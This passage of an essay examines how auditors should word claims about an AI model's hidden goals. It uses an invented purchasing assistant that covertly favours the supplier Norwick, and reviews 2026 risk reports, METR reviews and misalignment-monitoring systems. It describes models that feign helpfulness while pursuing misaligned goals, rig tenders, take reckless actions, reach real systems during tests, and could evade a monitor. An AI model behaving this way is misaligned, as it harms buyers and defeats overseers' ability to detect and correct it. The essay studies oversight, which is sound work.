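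People have the same difficulty with animals, but they can start from good guesses because most animals want to feed, flee, fight and mate. According to the paper, it is much less certain which drives, if any, to attribute to language models.

Suppose one interpreter reports that the target wants to increase Norwick's sales, and another reports that it wants to promote whichever supplier gets the most praise online. If Norwick gets the most praise for everything the company buys, the two reports predict the same purchases. They predict different purchases when the company needs a product for which another supplier gets more praise. There is a fact of the matter about which report is right, though the reviewer may not know it, and she can find it out by creating such a case.

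This is different from real indeterminacy, in which no possible situation would separate the two descriptions. The worrying cases are nearly always of the first kind. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with misaligned objectives may still seem competent and helpful, because behaving well serves its objectives for the time being. "It wants to help" and "it wants to seem helpful until it has more control" fit the same record so far, but they differ about what the model will do later, which is why the second is frightening. If two descriptions really agreed about every possible situation, it would make no difference to anyone's safety which one the reviewer wrote down. (The same paper also warns that current evidence of deliberate scheming is limited and often anecdotal.)

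Philosophers who think there is a fact about a system's goals disagree about what kind of fact it is. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having that goal. A reviewer who agrees with him should judge the Norwick claim by how well it predicts the model's behaviour. For her, "no other hidden goal" would mean roughly that adding another goal to the description would not improve those predictions.

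Others think a goal must be represented inside the system and help cause what it does. On this view, a model could have a goal that never showed in its behaviour, so its internals matter more than its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several theories, of this and other kinds, to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory written in ordinary sentences. The sentences in the memory have meanings and directly affect what the agent does. The paper concludes that such agents fit the hypothesis that thinking is done in a language-like code, which in their case is English.

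This would make the reviewer's job easy if the Norwick goal were in the memory, because she could read the sentence, delete it and see whether the favouritism stopped. But a goal that arose in training is somewhere in the network's numbers, so she would again have to argue about feature 4,417.

*AI Wellbeing* reaches the same conclusion about language agents from narrow dispositionalism, the view that beliefs and desires are dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. This comes close to treating a goal as a disposition to steer towards an outcome. Such a view can leave borderline cases, such as a model that chooses Norwick 51 per cent of the time when two offers are equal. It isn't clear that this model aims at anything, but the model that pays £90 for a £60 chair is not a borderline case.

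One theory in the paper, psychofunctionalism, might rule out desires in machines. It holds that a desire is whatever plays the role that scientific psychology finds desires playing, and language agents are built so differently from people that they may have nothing that plays it. Some researchers, such as Murray Shanahan, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. If so, the goal may belong to the character, and different instructions may produce another character who doesn't care about Norwick.

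The buyer loses £30 a chair whichever of these theories is right, so the reviewer can protect the buyer without choosing between them. But she can learn something from each. Shanahan's suggestion, for example, gives her a good reason to ask which instructions the target was following during the audit, because a report that is correct about the model as a purchasing assistant may be wrong about the same model under different instructions.

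### Believing a claim and working with it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. Someone who believes a claim is, roughly, disposed to feel that it is true, while someone who accepts it adopts a policy of using it as a premise. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent whether or not she believes it.

People can accept something they think is probably false. The engineers who set the assistant's spending limits should assume it has a goal nobody has found, even if they consider this unlikely, because the limits have to work in that case too. Colleagues writing its user manual can assume it has no such goal. The two groups aren't contradicting each other, because each has adopted a premise for its own task.

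Accepting a claim still needs a justification, but of a different kind. It depends largely on what would happen if the claim were false, and so on the safeguards in place. A company could easily abuse this. If it had failed to show that its model had no other hidden goal, it might assume there was none and announce that it was "proceeding on that basis", and customers might mistake the assumption for a finding. The reviewer can make such abuse harder by stating the assumption and its limits in the same sentence.

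For the invented report, she might properly write:

- **On the tenders, after testing:** "In 43 of 50 tenders, the model included a requirement that only Norwick could meet. The previous version did so in 2 of 50."
- **On Norwick:** "We believe that the model favours Norwick. It recommended Norwick's more expensive product in 88 of 100 purchases and praised Norwick without good reason in most of the reviews we tried."
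- **On feature 4,417, if she hasn't tested it:** "The interpreter attributes the favouritism to feature 4,417. We have not tested this and do not rely on it."
- **On other goals:** "The interpreter reported no other hidden goal. We have not established that there is none. Until 1 June, we accept the use of the model for orders below £10,000, because a person approves anything larger. We will withdraw this if the model favours any supplier without explanation."

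The reviewer shouldn't write that the audit "confirmed" that the model has no other goals. She also shouldn't cite the interpreter's confidence as evidence unless someone has shown that its confident claims are right more often than its less confident ones.

### What companies and outside reviewers wrote in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic came close to claiming that Claude Opus 4.6 had no hidden goals. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". This is a weaker claim because it leaves room for harmless goals, goals the model pursues inconsistently, and bad behaviour in particular contexts. Anthropic also argues that the model could not have undermined the assessment, partly because it was not very reliable on complex tasks, but that argument gets weaker as models improve.

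Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and doesn't use the word "goals" in its main claims. It gives four grounds for this judgment. It says that two of them, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones, each make such misalignment "unlikely", and that the other two, which concern how training works, make it "somewhat unlikely".

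Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if people would have noticed any misalignment in them, and they relied on similar assessments to do so. If the assessments have a blind spot, then both the current assessment and the experience with earlier models may be unreliable. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may find mistakes in the argument, but its review is hardly an independent check.

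Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers with that access can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence a company describes, but not whether the company's tools overlooked something.

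METR had more evidence when it reviewed the sabotage report. According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted copy and other material, and the reviewers also based their impressions of how capable recent Anthropic models were, and how inclined they were to cheat, on outside research and their own tests. That research and those tests did not depend on Anthropic's choice of instrument.

The reviewer could say that a report doesn't adequately support its claim without saying that the claim is false. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* does this on another subject, the risk that models will automate research. It concludes of Anthropic's February report: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In November, after METR had received extensive non-public data, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's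 Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR thus judged how dangerous the models were separately from whether they had passed a threshold that should prompt more caution.

Some statements in system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, resemble the claim about feature 4,417. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that "interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Before accepting this, a reviewer would want to know whether the same internal patterns appear when the model reads about someone else breaking a rule. If they do, the patterns may represent the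 topic of rule-breaking rather than awareness that the model's own action breaks a rule.

Other statements are safer because they mention the instrument. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", a test in which AI systems probe a model and score its conduct. Leaving out "on our automated behavioral audit" turns a test result into a general claim about the model.

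The best real example of an AI-generated finding that something is absent concerns events rather than goals. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search, run by an AI agent, found three of them but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Staff found those transcripts while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

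This is a much more modest claim than "no other hidden goal", because it concerns a finite set of records, any of which a person could read. But Claude reviewed only about 2 per cent of the transcripts, so it would have missed an incident that left none of the expected signs. Finding the four known incidents is encouraging, but a scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so a scan that could find one could probably find the others.

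Companies can also monitor what a model does without first establishing its goals. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which probes read the activations of OpenAI's internal agents, an AI reviewer and an investigative agent examine suspicious cases, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond. The system is meant to catch unauthorised behaviour early enough to stop it. This approach suits someone whose working assumption is that a model may have a goal nobody has found. But it depends on the monitors capturing what the agents do. METR tested the version OpenAI was using in July 2026 and reported in October that an agent could have avoided it in several ways, and that it didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

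Monitoring after release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models at OpenAI to find misbehaviour from users' responses to it. This could well expose a model that gives rude or useless answers. It would be less likely to expose the Norwick goal, because a buyer who doesn't know that the cheaper chair exists would see no reason to complain.

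Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, combines an automated behavioural audit with an examination of the model's internals and a test of whether it protects its goals from being changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. But he thinks Anthropic's ratings are "a function of vibes", since the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He asks what higher number on the biology tests would have changed the rating. The same question applies to goals. If no audit result would have led a company to say its model had a dangerous goal, a favourable result is not evidence that the model has none.

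Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She says outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

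Publishing the evidence is much more feasible than making the interpreter transparent. For the Norwick report, it would mean releasing the prompts, the tenders, the results of turning off feature 4,417, and a record of every other goal the interpreter had looked for. That record would not rule out other goals, but a reader might notice that the interpreter had never tested the model on, say, job applications, and could then run that test.
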